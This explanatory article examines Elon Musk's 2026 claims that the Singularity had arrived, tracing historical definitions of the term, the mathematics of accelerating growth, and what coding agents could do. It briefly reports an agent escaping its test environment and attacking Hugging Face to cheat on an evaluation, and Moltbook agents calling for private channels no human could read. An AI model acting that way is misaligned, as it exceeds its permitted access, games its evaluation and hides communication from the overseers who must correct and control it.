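# Elon Musk's claim that 2026 is "the year of the Singularity"

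## What did Musk post, and what did he say he meant?

In January 2026 the businessman Elon Musk wrote two short posts on X, the social network he owned: "We have entered the Singularity" and "2026 is the year of the Singularity". The Singularity is a supposed point at which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee, though writers define it in several ways, some of them incompatible. Musk also ran xAI, which builds the AI model Grok, so he was competing in the industry he was describing. He had talked about the Singularity before, and he came back to it several times in 2026, most emphatically on 22 November, when he announced that superintelligence had arrived.

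A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. A coding agent is an AI model set up to write and correct software with little supervision. A person describes the program they want, and the agent writes the files, runs them, reads the error messages and tries again. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can do. Superintelligence means AI far better than the best people at virtually all intellectual tasks. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* sets out the usual account, in which AGI comes first, then starts improving its own abilities, and superintelligence follows. People who talk about the Singularity generally place it somewhere along that path, and much of the disagreement over Musk's posts is about where it belongs.

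### The January posts

Musk made the first post on 4 January, in reply to David Holz, the founder of Midjourney, whose software makes pictures from written descriptions. Holz had written that he had done more personal coding over the Christmas break than in the previous ten years. Musk answered, "We have entered the Singularity." *Has the Singularity Arrived?* (Pa Rock, 2026), a post on a personal blog, puts the reply at 3:00 a.m. but gives no time zone, so the exact time is uncertain.

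Holz's report is striking, but its significance depends on how much personal coding he did in those ten years. As the head of a company, he may have done so little that two good weeks would easily exceed it. Coding agents made such a holiday possible by letting someone with an idea and a free afternoon get a working program without typing most of the code. That is a real change in what one person can do, but it is far from machines surpassing human intelligence, and Musk didn't explain in his five-word post how one would lead to the other.

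It is unclear what prompted the second post, "2026 is the year of the Singularity", and it may not have been a reply. Electrek's *Musk claims Tesla will ‘make AGI’ after years of wrong AI predictions* (2026), which is very hostile to Musk, quotes both posts word for word but doesn't give their dates or any posts they answered.

The second post makes a slightly different claim from the first. "We have entered" means the threshold has already been crossed, while "the year of" covers twelve months, at least eleven of which were still to come, so the second post is partly a forecast. Readers could check it in December by asking whether 2026 had stood out from 2025 or 2024, but they have no similar way to check the first post.

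### The Moonshots interview

Musk gave his fullest explanation in a nearly three-hour episode of *Moonshots*, the podcast of the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, released on 6 January, two days after the reply to Holz. Diamandis and the investor Dave Blundin interviewed him at Tesla's factory in Austin, Texas. Stellar Moments' *Elon Musk on AGI, the Singularity, and Why China May Win* (2026), a written summary of the episode, dates the recording to December 2025, before the posts. Musk therefore already thought the Singularity had begun when he read about Holz's holiday, so the holiday can't have been what convinced him.

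The word "singularity" came up after Musk argued that AI and robots would make goods so cheap that saving for retirement would become pointless. Blundin remarked that nobody could predict how this would unfold, because AI was improving itself and the timeline kept accelerating. In the transcript from The Singju Post (2026), Musk replies that "it's called singularity for a reason" and that he does not know what happens after the event horizon. Diamandis then objected that "Ray" (evidently Ray Kurzweil, the futurist who expects the Singularity around 2045) had put it much too far out, and asked Musk for his own timeline. "We're in the singularity," Musk said. Diamandis agreed, and Musk and Blundin compared the moment to being at the top of a roller coaster.

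Nobody asked how Musk knew. In his introduction to the episode, Diamandis told listeners that the conversation had made it "crystal clear" to him that they were living through the Singularity. The roller coaster image fits poorly with the answer just before it, because at the top of a roller coaster the fast part has yet to start.

Musk came closest to saying what "Singularity" means when he compared it to an event horizon, the boundary around a black hole. Nothing that crosses the boundary gets back out, including light, so nobody outside can see what happens within. The comparison could mean either that we cannot see ahead or that we cannot go back. In the transcript, Musk's remark is about not being able to see ahead. LaPresse, an Italian news agency, reported the interview on 7 January with a different quotation, in which Musk calls the Singularity "a point of no return, similar to an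 event horizon". The transcript is the better guide to what he said. The difference matters because a society could lose the ability to forecast a technology and still be able to switch it off, which would be impossible past a point of no return.

If the claim is that nobody can predict what comes next, it seems inconsistent with the rest of the interview, in which Musk made several predictions. He expected white-collar work to disappear before manual work, prices to fall, humanoid robots to outnumber people, and "radical change, social unrest and immense prosperity" to come all at once. He also said that these were guesses and that he had not figured it all out. Perhaps one can foresee the direction of a change without the details. In that case, the event horizon is a metaphor for a lot of uncertainty about AI, which already existed in 2020.

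Stellar Moments prints "I call AI and robotics the supersonic tsunami. We're in the singularity" as a single remark, which makes it look like a definition. The two sentences come from different parts of the conversation, and the producers joined them for the episode's trailer. StationLM's *Elon Musk on AGI Timeline, US vs China, Job Markets, Clean Energy* (2026), a transcript with timings, places the joined quotation seven seconds into the episode. Musk made the tsunami remark while discussing jobs. He added that it was maybe a little alarming, and that this was good because people needed a wake-up call.

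Musk's comments about jobs suggest part of what he thought had already begun. He claimed that AI could "right now" do half or more of white-collar jobs, meaning any work that involves only information and not moving physical things. He attributed the lack of visible upheaval to inertia, since people keep working as they always have until a competitor forces them to stop. He gave the example of human computers, people whose job was to do sums at desks and who once filled whole buildings. One laptop with a spreadsheet now outdoes several hundred of them. Musk then asked his hosts to imagine a spreadsheet in which a person still calculated a few of the cells by hand. It would be slower and less reliable than a fully automatic one, and he thought companies that were entirely AI would "demolish" the others for the same reason.

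This argument explains why the gain from automation might stay small for a long time and then jump when the last human step is removed. A process that mixes human and automated steps runs at the speed of its slowest part. But if inertia hides the effects, an office that looks the same as it did in 2023 is no evidence against Musk, and he can say that the Singularity is here whatever the office looks like. The argument needs a date by which competition should have overcome the inertia, and Musk didn't give one in that exchange.

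Later in the interview, according to Stellar Moments, Musk said that when the chess program Stockfish plays itself, it makes moves that no human understands. He expected AI to reach the same point in every field and pose questions that people could not understand, let alone answer. He also called humans "the biological bootloader for digital super intelligence". A bootloader is a small program that runs when a computer is switched on, and its only function is to start the larger system. Musk said silicon circuits could not have evolved by themselves in a salt pond, so something biological had to come first and build them.

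Both comparisons describe a future, as do several smaller remarks that show how little Musk was claiming for the AI of the day. He called Grok 4, then his company's best-known model, "primitive at this point". Near the start of the interview, he said that he was spending a lot of his own time on chip design and that it would be nice to hand the work to an AI. Blundin had tried designing a circuit with AI a couple of weeks earlier and reported that it was "not happening yet". Musk told him it would happen very soon. Chip design bears closely on the singularity claim because AI runs on chips. An AI that designed better chips for itself would be a case of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps to build still better AI. Blundin expected AI to be able to do this soon, and Musk largely went along with him. But in December 2025, when Musk said "we're in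 the singularity", he was still doing the design work with people.

A few weeks later, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Musk predicted that AI would become smarter than any human at the end of 2026 or in 2027, according to ForkLog's *Musk Predicts Optimus Launch and AGI Emergence by 2026* (2026). By his own account, then, no such AI existed when he said on 4 January that "we" had entered the Singularity. His use of the term therefore did not require one, unlike the working definition above, in which machine intelligence passes human intelligence first.

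Musk told Diamandis that he had been quite pessimistic about AI but had decided to look on the bright side, because for one's quality of life it was better to be "an optimist and wrong than a pessimist and right". He was talking about whether AI would turn out well, not whether the Singularity has begun. Still, he said he chose his outlook for its effect on his quality of life, which is a reason to discount his enthusiasm somewhat.

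### Before and after January

In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the psychologist Gary Marcus dates Musk's talk of the Singularity to 2017 and says Musk "more or less said it" again in 2025. Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI companies, treats all this as one repeated claim. Electrek's list of Musk's yearly AI predictions also puts the Singularity under 2025, but the body of the same article dates the two posts to 2026, so the list may be wrong. If Marcus is right, the January posts are weaker evidence of a change over that Christmas than their wording suggests, because Musk had been talking this way since 2017 and didn't need the coding agents of late 2025 to prompt him.

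The next occasion after January was Moltbook, a social network whose members are AI agents. According to Ma (2026), in *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk*, the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger had written an agent, first called Clawdbot, then Moltbot, then OpenClaw, that could manage a calendar, shop online, read files and send messages for its owner. Moltbook gave these agents somewhere to post. Some swapped technical advice, such as how to automate Android phones. One complained about its human, and another claimed to have a sister. The post that worried people most called for private spaces where neither the server nor any human could read what agents wrote to each other. Ma cautions that people may have written some of the most sensational posts themselves or prompted their bots to write them.

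On Friday 30 January, Bill Lee, a board member of the cryptocurrency company BitGo, wrote of Moltbook, "We're in the singularity", and Musk replied, "Yeah." The next day, Musk responded to a post by Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder and former head of AI at Tesla, with "Just the very early stages of the singularity." He added that humanity was using much less than a billionth of the Sun's power.

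It is hard to find a warning in Musk's words, though Fortune's headline calls them one and Ma describes his take as ominous. Karpathy did give a warning, calling the network a computer security "nightmare" and saying it resembled the toddler version of a science-fiction takeover. Musk's second sentence is about energy, and it makes sense only to someone who has heard him discuss the subject before. On *Moonshots* he had measured the progress of civilisation on the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by how much energy they command; a civilisation at level two uses the entire output of its star. He said there that about half a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, and guessed that people use roughly 1% of what they could use on Earth. Together, those figures mean that humanity uses about five trillionths of the Sun's output, some two hundred times less than a billionth. So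 "very early" seems to have meant early on a scale that ends with a star's whole output, where nearly everything that could happen in a human lifetime is early.

In July, Musk wrote "We are in the Singularity" after an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, in order to cheat on an evaluation. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, reports that Musk was replying to a post about recent AI advances that included the attack. Live Science reports that Musk himself pointed to several recent incidents, including the hacking of outside systems and the solution of open problems in mathematics. If Quiroz-Gutierrez is right, someone else made the list and Musk endorsed it. Either way, this was the first of his Singularity posts in 2026 to come with something like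 a body of evidence, since in January he had been replying to one man's account of his holiday.

Then, on 22 November, Musk posted, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity." Mark (2026), in *Elon Musk*, an entry on Investment Watch Blog, embeds the post. X encodes the time of posting in each post's ID number, and the number in Mark's link gives a time of about 11:27 a.m. UTC. Musk was replying to Liv Boeree, a former poker professional who now hosts a podcast, according to srmanuel (2026), in *Welcome to the Singularity*, a copy of an item from the news site Ticker that a user posted on the forum Free Republic later that day. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem open since 1859, had come out that month. Srmanuel's copy omits what Boeree had written, so it is unclear whether she and Musk were discussing the proof.

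### Did he ever give a criterion?

Saying that we have entered the Singularity and are in its "very early stages" makes sense only if the Singularity is a stretch of time, like an industrial revolution, and not a single point. Musk seems to think of it as a stretch of time, since on 30 January he agreed that "we're in" it and the next day said that it was only just starting.

In the November post, Musk wrote that superintelligence had arrived, which is a different and much stronger claim than any he had made before. Superintelligence means AI far better than the best people at virtually all intellectual tasks, and that can be checked field by field. By using the word "unequivocal", he also committed himself to a case so clear that nobody could reasonably dispute it, which he had not done in earlier posts. But the "Welcome" that follows reads as though his readers were only now entering the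 Singularity. If the Singularity begins with superintelligence, nobody had entered it in January, when Musk himself still expected AI smarter than any human to come later. If it began before superintelligence, the January post must have relied on an earlier marker, which he has not named.

Marcus complained in the summer that none of the executives talking about the Singularity had defined it, and that as far as he knew only he had even asked them to. His complaint still seems to apply to Musk's posts. The interview contains some material for a definition, though Musk never used it that way. The Singularity could be the point at which people can no longer see ahead, but Musk went on forecasting. His chess comparison suggests a more promising test, which is whether AI produces results that the best specialists cannot follow. Mathematicians or chip designers could answer that. But by Stellar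 Moments' account, Musk thought in December 2025 that this was up to a year away, so the post of 4 January was early by that test too. Energy gives him a scale for measuring progress, but he doesn't say what level would mark the start of the Singularity.

On a less flattering reading, Musk uses the word mostly as a cheer. Srmanuel's copy of the Ticker item includes a second Singularity post from 22 November, about version 15 of Full Self-Driving, Tesla's driving software. Musk had claimed a 25-fold improvement in safety for this version, and he again commented "Welcome to the singularity". The report is second-hand, and the post may have been a joke. If the report is accurate, Musk used the same greeting on the same day for the arrival of superintelligence and for a software update to his cars, and it is hard to think of a criterion that both would meet.

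## What does "the Singularity" mean, and how could one tell that it had begun?

Musk never gave a criterion for the Singularity, so anyone checking his claim has to borrow one from the people who gave the word its meaning, and they meant different things by it. The mathematician John von Neumann was talking about technology in general, and the statistician I. J. Good about a machine that could design better machines. Vernor Vinge, who wrote science fiction and taught mathematics, meant the arrival of minds greater than human ones. Kurzweil expects people to merge with their computers. The philosopher David Chalmers later turned Good's idea into an argument whose premises readers can dispute individually. Whether a given year counts as "the year of the Singularity" could therefore depend on which writer's definition one uses.

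### Von Neumann and Good

The earliest use of the term that later writers cite is in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958). Ulam recalls a conversation with his friend von Neumann about how technology and ways of living kept changing faster. It seemed to them that humanity was "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. Ulam paraphrases the conversation in one sentence and doesn't make clear which of the two men came up with the word.

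Later writers have relied heavily on that sentence. Live Science credits von Neumann with the idea of a point beyond which people can neither predict nor control technology, but Ulam doesn't mention prediction, control or intelligent machines, although von Neumann helped to invent the computer. Just before that sentence, Ulam quotes von Neumann's worry that people might lose interest in science and that "entirely different things may occupy the human mind in the future". *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) presents the sentence as a quotation from von Neumann and leaves out the words about changes in "the mode of human life". The full remark is at least as much about how people live as about what their machines can do.

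"Essential singularity" is also a technical term. In complex analysis, it means a point near which a function doesn't settle towards any value, not even infinity. The two mathematicians would have known this, though they may have been using the term loosely.

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could then design a better one still. If this recursive self-improvement kept accelerating, the result would be a runaway rise in ability, which Good called an intelligence explosion. He thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably be built in the twentieth century, and that it would be the last invention people needed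 to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

Good was wrong about the date, and his definition is stricter than necessary for his argument. A machine that surpasses everyone at everything will certainly be good at designing machines, but an AI could be excellent at designing AI and still be mediocre at diplomacy or writing novels. So an intelligence explosion could start before any machine met his definition.

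### Vinge and the signs beforehand

Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), written for a NASA-sponsored symposium, did the most to popularize the term. He described the Singularity as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new ...". It would be caused by the creation of intelligence greater than human intelligence. Without that, he thought, people would get a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed, which would not count as the Singularity.

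Vinge saw several ways the Singularity could happen. Someone might build a superhumanly intelligent computer, or a large network might "wake up" together with its users. People might become so closely tied to their computers that the combination was superhuman, or biologists might improve the brain itself. He wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, a range that includes 2026. He gave specific dates because a friendly critic had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising such things for thirty years, and a prediction for "the next thirty years" could be postponed forever.

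He also tried to predict what people would see beforehand. Machines would take over increasingly high-level work, leaving truly productive work to a shrinking elite. Ideas would spread faster. When he began writing, a radical idea seemed to take decades to sink in, and by 1993 it seemed to take about eighteen months, though he admitted that he might just be losing his imagination with age. Other artists, like science-fiction writers before them, would be unable to imagine anything past the near future. Talk of the Singularity would grow until the idea was commonplace.

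By that last sign, Musk's posts are themselves evidence for the Singularity, which suggests that the sign is not very useful. The others come in degrees and can be partly present for decades, so it is hard to see how anyone could use them to identify a single year. Vinge thought he could already see some of them in 1993, when his examples of automation were computer algebra and design software.

Vinge's sign that the Singularity was *not* coming is more useful, because he said when it would appear. In that case, he expected hardware improvements to level off in the early 2000s because engineers would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of designing hardware. Processor clock speeds did stall in the middle of that decade, but computing power per dollar kept rising. Kurzweil, in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), puts the gain since his 2005 book at about 11,200 times. The levelling-off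 that Vinge described therefore did not happen when he said it would. This removes one reason to rule out the Singularity, but it falls far short of showing that the Singularity has begun.

### Kurzweil's two dates

Kurzweil's predictions centre on two dates, 2029 and 2045. People often mention only the second, but the first is closer to what Musk was talking about. Kurzweil has predicted since 1999 that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. In this test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to work out which is which. Kurzweil means a demanding version, with rules he agreed for a bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. He points out that a program would have to hide some of its abilities to pass, because solving any mathematics problem instantly would give it away.

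In his 2005 book, Kurzweil describes the Singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast, and affects people so deeply, that it permanently transforms human life. In a set of questions and answers about the book, he calls machines that match human intelligence, far exceed it and merge with people "just the precursor." In his account, the Singularity itself comes later, when machines redesign themselves so quickly that unenhanced people cannot follow the progress. He expects this in 2045 and predicts that the machine intelligence created that year will be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005.

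The billion in Kurzweil's definition looks arbitrary. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* asks why the events he predicts for the early 2030s would not already be a profound and disruptive transformation, and nothing in his definition seems to answer this. Kurzweil has also changed the definition. In his 2024 book, he expects that people will begin extending their brains with layers of virtual neurons in the cloud in the 2030s, and will multiply their intelligence by millions by 2045. He now defines the Singularity as this merger, whereas the earlier questions and answers treated merging as a step towards it.

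On *Moonshots*, Diamandis and Musk were talking about a different event from the one Kurzweil predicts for 2045, though they seemed to be correcting his date. Diamandis could have noticed the difference, since he had praised the 2024 book in a quotation on its cover. Kurzweil's comparable prediction is human-level AI by 2029, two or three years after the date Musk gave at Davos for AI smarter than any human, so Kurzweil is hardly a sceptic.

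### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, noticed how loosely people were using the word. Some meant only that technology changes ever faster, with consequences that nobody can predict. Taken very strictly, it meant that speed and intelligence go to infinity. Chalmers chose what he considered the core sense, which is Good's intelligence explosion, and set out the case for it roughly as follows:

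1. People will create AI of at least human level before long.
2. Once such AI exists, AI more intelligent than any human will follow soon after.
3. Once AI more intelligent than any human exists, superintelligence will follow soon after.
4. Therefore there will be superintelligence before too long.

Every line of Chalmers's argument includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop. Chalmers also defines superintelligence as intelligence at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse, a much higher standard than the usual definition. If Musk meant this kind when he referred to "unequivocal super intelligence" in November, his claim was extraordinary.

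For the first premise, Chalmers argued that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too. He also argued that the brain seems to be a machine, and that people should eventually be able to copy it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second premise depends on an "extendible" method, his term for one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Machine learning is extendible because one can improve the learning procedure or run it for longer, but copying a brain is not obviously so, since a more faithful copy is no more intelligent than the original.

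The third premise decides whether there is an explosion. It depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He saw that this could fail. If a 10% gain in one generation leads to only 5% in the next, then 2.5%, and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%, however many generations follow. Machines could then keep improving themselves with little effect outside the laboratory.

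Chalmers also stated the argument without relying on a single thing called intelligence. It requires only an ability that amplifies itself, such as programming. If AI that programs well can build AI that programs better, programming ability would grow explosively, and so would any ability that rises with it. Other abilities would not change. The process could even start with a system well below human level overall, as long as it was good enough at improving itself.

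None of this supports any particular year. Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He said he would be surprised to see human-level AI by 2040, and he gave it a somewhat better than even chance before 2100. In a later reply to commentators, he defined a singularity as a rapid increase to superintelligence in which each generation of systems creates more intelligent ones. This definition depends heavily on the word "rapid," which he deliberately left loose.

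### Fast growth and growth that ends in infinity

Mathematicians use "singularity" for a point where a function stops having a sensible value. Kurzweil gives the example of y = 1/x. As x shrinks towards zero, y grows past any limit, and at zero it has no value. A technology would have a singularity in this sense only if it grew past every limit before some fixed date, which exponential growth never does, however fast it is.

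Growth is exponential when a quantity x grows at a rate proportional to its size, or dx/dt = kx. The doubling time is (ln 2)/k, however large x is. With k = 0.03, or about 3% a year, x doubles every 23.1 years.

Now suppose growth is proportional to the *square* of the level, so that dx/dt = kx². The percentage growth rate is then kx, which rises as x rises. If x starts at x0, then x = x0/(1 − k·x0·t). The denominator reaches zero at t = 1/(k·x0), when x becomes infinite. With x0 = 1 and k = 0.03, this happens after 33.3 years. The first doubling takes 16.7 years, the next 8.3, then 4.2, each half as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings fit into 33.3 years for the same reason that the infinite sum 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... equals one.

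| Years from the start | Level if growth is proportional to the level | Level if growth is proportional to its square |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 16.7 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 25 | 2.12 | 4 |
| 29.2 | 2.40 | 8 |
| 31.3 | 2.55 | 16 |
| 33.3 | 2.72 | infinite |

Both columns start out growing at 3% a year, but in the right-hand one the growth feeds back into the growth rate. Chalmers describes how this might happen with computers, in what he calls a speed explosion. Suppose designers need two years of their own working time to double the speed of a computer. Once the designers are programs running on those computers, each doubling makes them work twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and the whole infinite series is over in four years.

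No physical quantity can do this. Computers need matter and energy, and signals inside them cannot travel faster than light, so the formula would exceed physical limits well before the date when it reaches infinity. Chalmers accepts this but replies that speed and intelligence could still rise to those limits, which are probably far above the human level. Kurzweil says explicitly that his growth rates stay finite, and he uses the word "singularity" as a metaphor. The formula can still describe growth before a limit takes hold, while each doubling takes about half as long as the last. It also gives a latest date by which that pattern must end.

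A well-known example is *Doomsday*, a 1960 paper by von Foerster, Mora and Amiot. It calculated that if the human population kept growing as it had for two thousand years, it would approach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. The exact day was mostly a joke, but the curve was a serious fit to the data. *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, by Willms, reports that they used twenty-four estimates of past population and found growth roughly proportional to the square of the number of people. In 1994 the real population was still above their projection. *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, by Yakovenko, repeated the calculation with data up to 2023 and found that growth had followed this kind of curve from about 1700, and that the curve would reach infinity in 2030.

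The prediction failed. The date passed nine days before Musk announced superintelligence, with a little over eight billion people alive. *End of the world in 2026?* says that the population had left the curve by around 2000, and that the equation went wrong because it included no limit on resources. Falling birth rates seem a better explanation than scarcity, but the equation left those out too. The curve fit well for centuries and then stopped fitting without obvious warning, which is a problem for anyone fitting similar curves to AI.

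### Five readings, each with a test

Going by these sources, Musk's claim could mean at least five different things. One could be true while the others are false, so each needs its own test.

If the Singularity means that AI accelerates its own development, as Good and Chalmers described it, one could look for it by measuring how long equal gains in AI's abilities take. The intervals should keep getting shorter, and AI's own work should be the reason, since buying five times as many chips would also speed up a company's progress. Whether such a speed-up reinforces itself depends on how much each gain in ability adds to the next.

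If the Singularity means that AI surpasses people at all intellectual work, one can test for it by asking specialists in every field to name a task at which the best people still beat the best AI. One convincing example would show that it hasn't happened. The neuroscientist Anil Seth uses this strict definition. He told Live Science that being very good at a large number of things "is not being in the singularity". Speed complicates the comparison. Vinge called a human-like mind that merely runs very fast "weak superhumanity", and doubted that a thousand years of a dog's thinking would produce any human insight. Chalmers likewise did not count extra speed as extra intelligence. A fair test should therefore include problems that people fail to solve even with plenty of time.

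If "the Singularity" means that events escape prediction or control, two tests are needed, because people could lose the ability to predict events without losing control of them, or the reverse. To test prediction, one can compare what informed people wrote down in advance with what happened. Some error is normal, and the financial crisis of 2008 surprised nearly everyone without being a singularity. If a singularity in this sense had begun, errors should grow, even in forecasts only a few months ahead, and forecasters who try to correct for past mistakes should still miss. To test control, one can look for cases in which the people in charge try to stop or undo something and cannot.

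If the Singularity means an explosion in economic growth, the growth rate itself has to climb. A world economy that grows by 3% a year doubles in about 23 years. An explosion would cut the doubling time to a few years and then to less, much as in the right-hand column of the table. The economist William Nordhaus has devised tests for earlier signs in the statistics. None of the five writers defined the Singularity by economic growth, but it would be surprising if the economy carried on as before once a machine could do all the work of inventors.

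The remaining reading is Kurzweil's merger of people with machines, and it is possible to settle that one straight away.

### Have people merged with machines?

The test is whether people can connect their brains to AI and think better as a result. Brain-computer interfaces pick up electrical signals from the brain and turn them into commands for a computer. Musk's company Neuralink put its first implant into a patient in January 2024. The implant has about a thousand electrodes and let the patient, a paralysed man, move a cursor by thinking about it. Other groups have turned brain signals into text or a synthetic voice for people who cannot speak. These devices restore abilities that injury or illness took away, but nobody has shown that one makes a healthy person more intelligent. A thousand electrodes is also very few for a brain that has, by Kurzweil's count, a hundred trillion connections.

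The merger had not happened in 2026, and Kurzweil doesn't expect the link to the cloud before the 2030s. The more extreme idea of copying a mind into a computer is even further off. Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, called it "total gibberish right now" in Live Science. He suspects that people who promote the AI Singularity deliberately confuse the two.

If using phones and chatbots counts as merging with machines, the merger is not new. As early as 1993, Vinge remarked that somebody with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any existing written intelligence test. Musk's posts don't mention merging, and his bootloader comparison suggests that people will hand over to machines instead.

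### Would anyone notice at the time?

Seth thinks people will be able to identify the Singularity only in hindsight. He told Live Science that from any point on an exponential curve, the way ahead looks impossibly steep and the past looks flat, so people's feeling that they are at a critical point is not evidence that they are.

In 2005 Kurzweil wrote that the transition was in its "early stages" and that the main trends were beginning to reach the "knee of the curve", where growth becomes noticeable. In 2024 he wrote that the world had entered the sharply steepening part in the early 2020s. But a true exponential has no knee. The apparent bend depends on the scale of the graph, so rescaling the vertical axis can move it to any year. Musk's claim that the Singularity is in its "very early stages" has the same weakness.

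But Seth's argument applies to how steep a curve looks, and to curves whose doubling time is constant. People can find out whether doubling times are getting shorter by measuring the intervals between doublings. The self-improvement reading therefore has a beginning that people could in principle notice as it happens, though they would need several intervals and good measurements. In the worked example, the two curves stand at 1.35 and 1.43 after ten years, a difference that a 10% measurement error would hide. Even a clear speed-up could fade, as in Chalmers's case of 5% and then 2.5%. An observer could say at the time that AI was speeding up its own development, but would have to wait to learn whether it was an explosion.

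AI that surpasses people at all intellectual work would be easier to recognise, because specialists can compare AI with people at any time, without needing to know the future. They might still argue for months about the last few tasks. A merger would be noticeable too.

If operators order a system to stop and it carries on, they know at once that they have lost control of it. But nobody can know at once that the loss is permanent, so only hindsight could confirm the "point of no return" in LaPresse's version of Musk's remark. Failures of prediction also take time to show, since nobody can judge a forecast before its deadline. Economic evidence takes the longest. Statisticians publish growth figures months late and then revise them, and one very good year may be only a recovery from a bad one, so a convincing case would require several years of rising growth.

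Vinge expected the triggering event to surprise even the researchers, who would have thought they were only adjusting a few parameters. He expected the human era to end within a month or two of that event, or perhaps a day or two. Musk's first post is now eleven months old. The only reading of his claim that anyone could have checked on 4 January was the one about surpassing people, which Musk himself forecast at Davos was still in the future.

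## What could coding agents do when Musk posted?

When Holz wrote about his Christmas break, programmers were still getting used to a new generation of coding agents. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 at about the same time. Several programmers remember both as November releases, though Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a reference page on AI testing, dates GPT-5.2 to December.

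A language model by itself only produces text. To make a coding agent, developers connect it to a program called a scaffold or harness, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, that lets it act on a computer. The model reads the request and the existing files and writes a plan. It then writes a command, such as one that changes a few lines in a file, and the harness runs it and returns the result as text. After an edit, the model usually runs the tests, which are small programs that check whether the software behaves as it should. If a test fails, the model reads the error message, changes the code and runs the tests again, repeating this until they pass or the agent runs out of time or money.

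Programmers had been using such loops for much of 2025, and in November the models inside them got better. A small improvement can matter a lot when a job has many steps. Metavert gives the example of a job with twenty steps. If each step has a 95% chance of success, the whole job succeeds only 36% of the time. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the job succeeds 82% of the time. This arithmetic is too simple, because real agents can notice and fix some of their mistakes, but it suggests how a small improvement in the model could turn a tool that usually failed into one that usually worked.

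### What programmers reported that winter

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) described something like this on 4 January, the day of Musk's reply to Holz. He wrote that the two models felt like an inflection point, where an incremental improvement "tips across an invisible capability line" and many harder coding problems suddenly become solvable. Martin Fowler (2026), in *November Inflection*, agreed in May and gave most of the credit to Opus 4.5 running in Claude Code. He also quoted Adam Tornhill, who had programmed for almost four decades and wrote his last line of code by hand in late 2025. Tornhill has released plenty of software since, all of it written by agents he directs.

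Fowler thinks the Christmas break reinforced the change, because people who had been too busy to try the new models had two weeks free. That would help explain why so many of them posted about it at once around New Year, even though the models had already been out for weeks.

The most widely read report came from Jaana Dogan, a principal engineer at Google. SmarterX (2026), a marketing company's blog, quotes her post of 2 January. Her colleagues had been trying since the previous year to build a system to coordinate many AI agents. She gave Claude Code a description of the problem, and "it generated what we built last year in an hour."

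Comparing the agent's hour with Google's year probably overstates what the agent did. Dogan also wrote that there were various options and that not everyone at Google was aligned, so some of the year had presumably gone on disagreements about what to build, which an agent with a clear description can skip. She also knew far more about the problem in January than her colleagues had known when they started. A fairer test would give the agent a description written by someone who hadn't already spent a year on the problem. Still, at the start of 2025, few people would have expected an agent to produce such a system in an hour.

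One honest report is enough to show that an agent can do something at least once. When many experienced programmers change how they work within a few weeks, their tools have probably changed too. But people post about their best results, and some have a stake in the product. Jackson Kernion, who wrote that Opus 4.5 was "as much AGI as I ever hoped for", worked at Anthropic. Such reports are particularly poor evidence of how much time AI saves on average, because people are bad at estimating how long they would have taken without it.

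METR (2026), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, but the median estimates of how much more *valuable* their work had become were only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording. Gains in speed and value can differ because AI makes some tasks so quick that people start doing them for the first time. For example, a researcher might use an agent to build an interactive data display in an afternoon. Building it by hand would have taken a week, which nobody would have thought worthwhile.

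METR also looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed about the survey replied, and keen users may have been more likely to answer. METR's own staff, who knew how wrong such estimates had been in the past, reported smaller gains than any other group.

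### How to measure a time horizon

METR also tests the agents directly. Its best-known measure is the time horizon. A model with a five-hour horizon succeeds on half its attempts at tasks that take a skilled person five hours. The hours measure the difficulty of the tasks rather than how long the model works, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

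METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure:

1. METR collects self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can mark automatically. They range from seconds of human work to more than a day.
2. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks against the clock. METR averages the times of those who succeed, using the geometric mean, which stops one very slow person from dominating. Where it has no good timings, it uses an expert's estimate.
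3. An agent attempts each task several times, usually six or eight, and METR marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.
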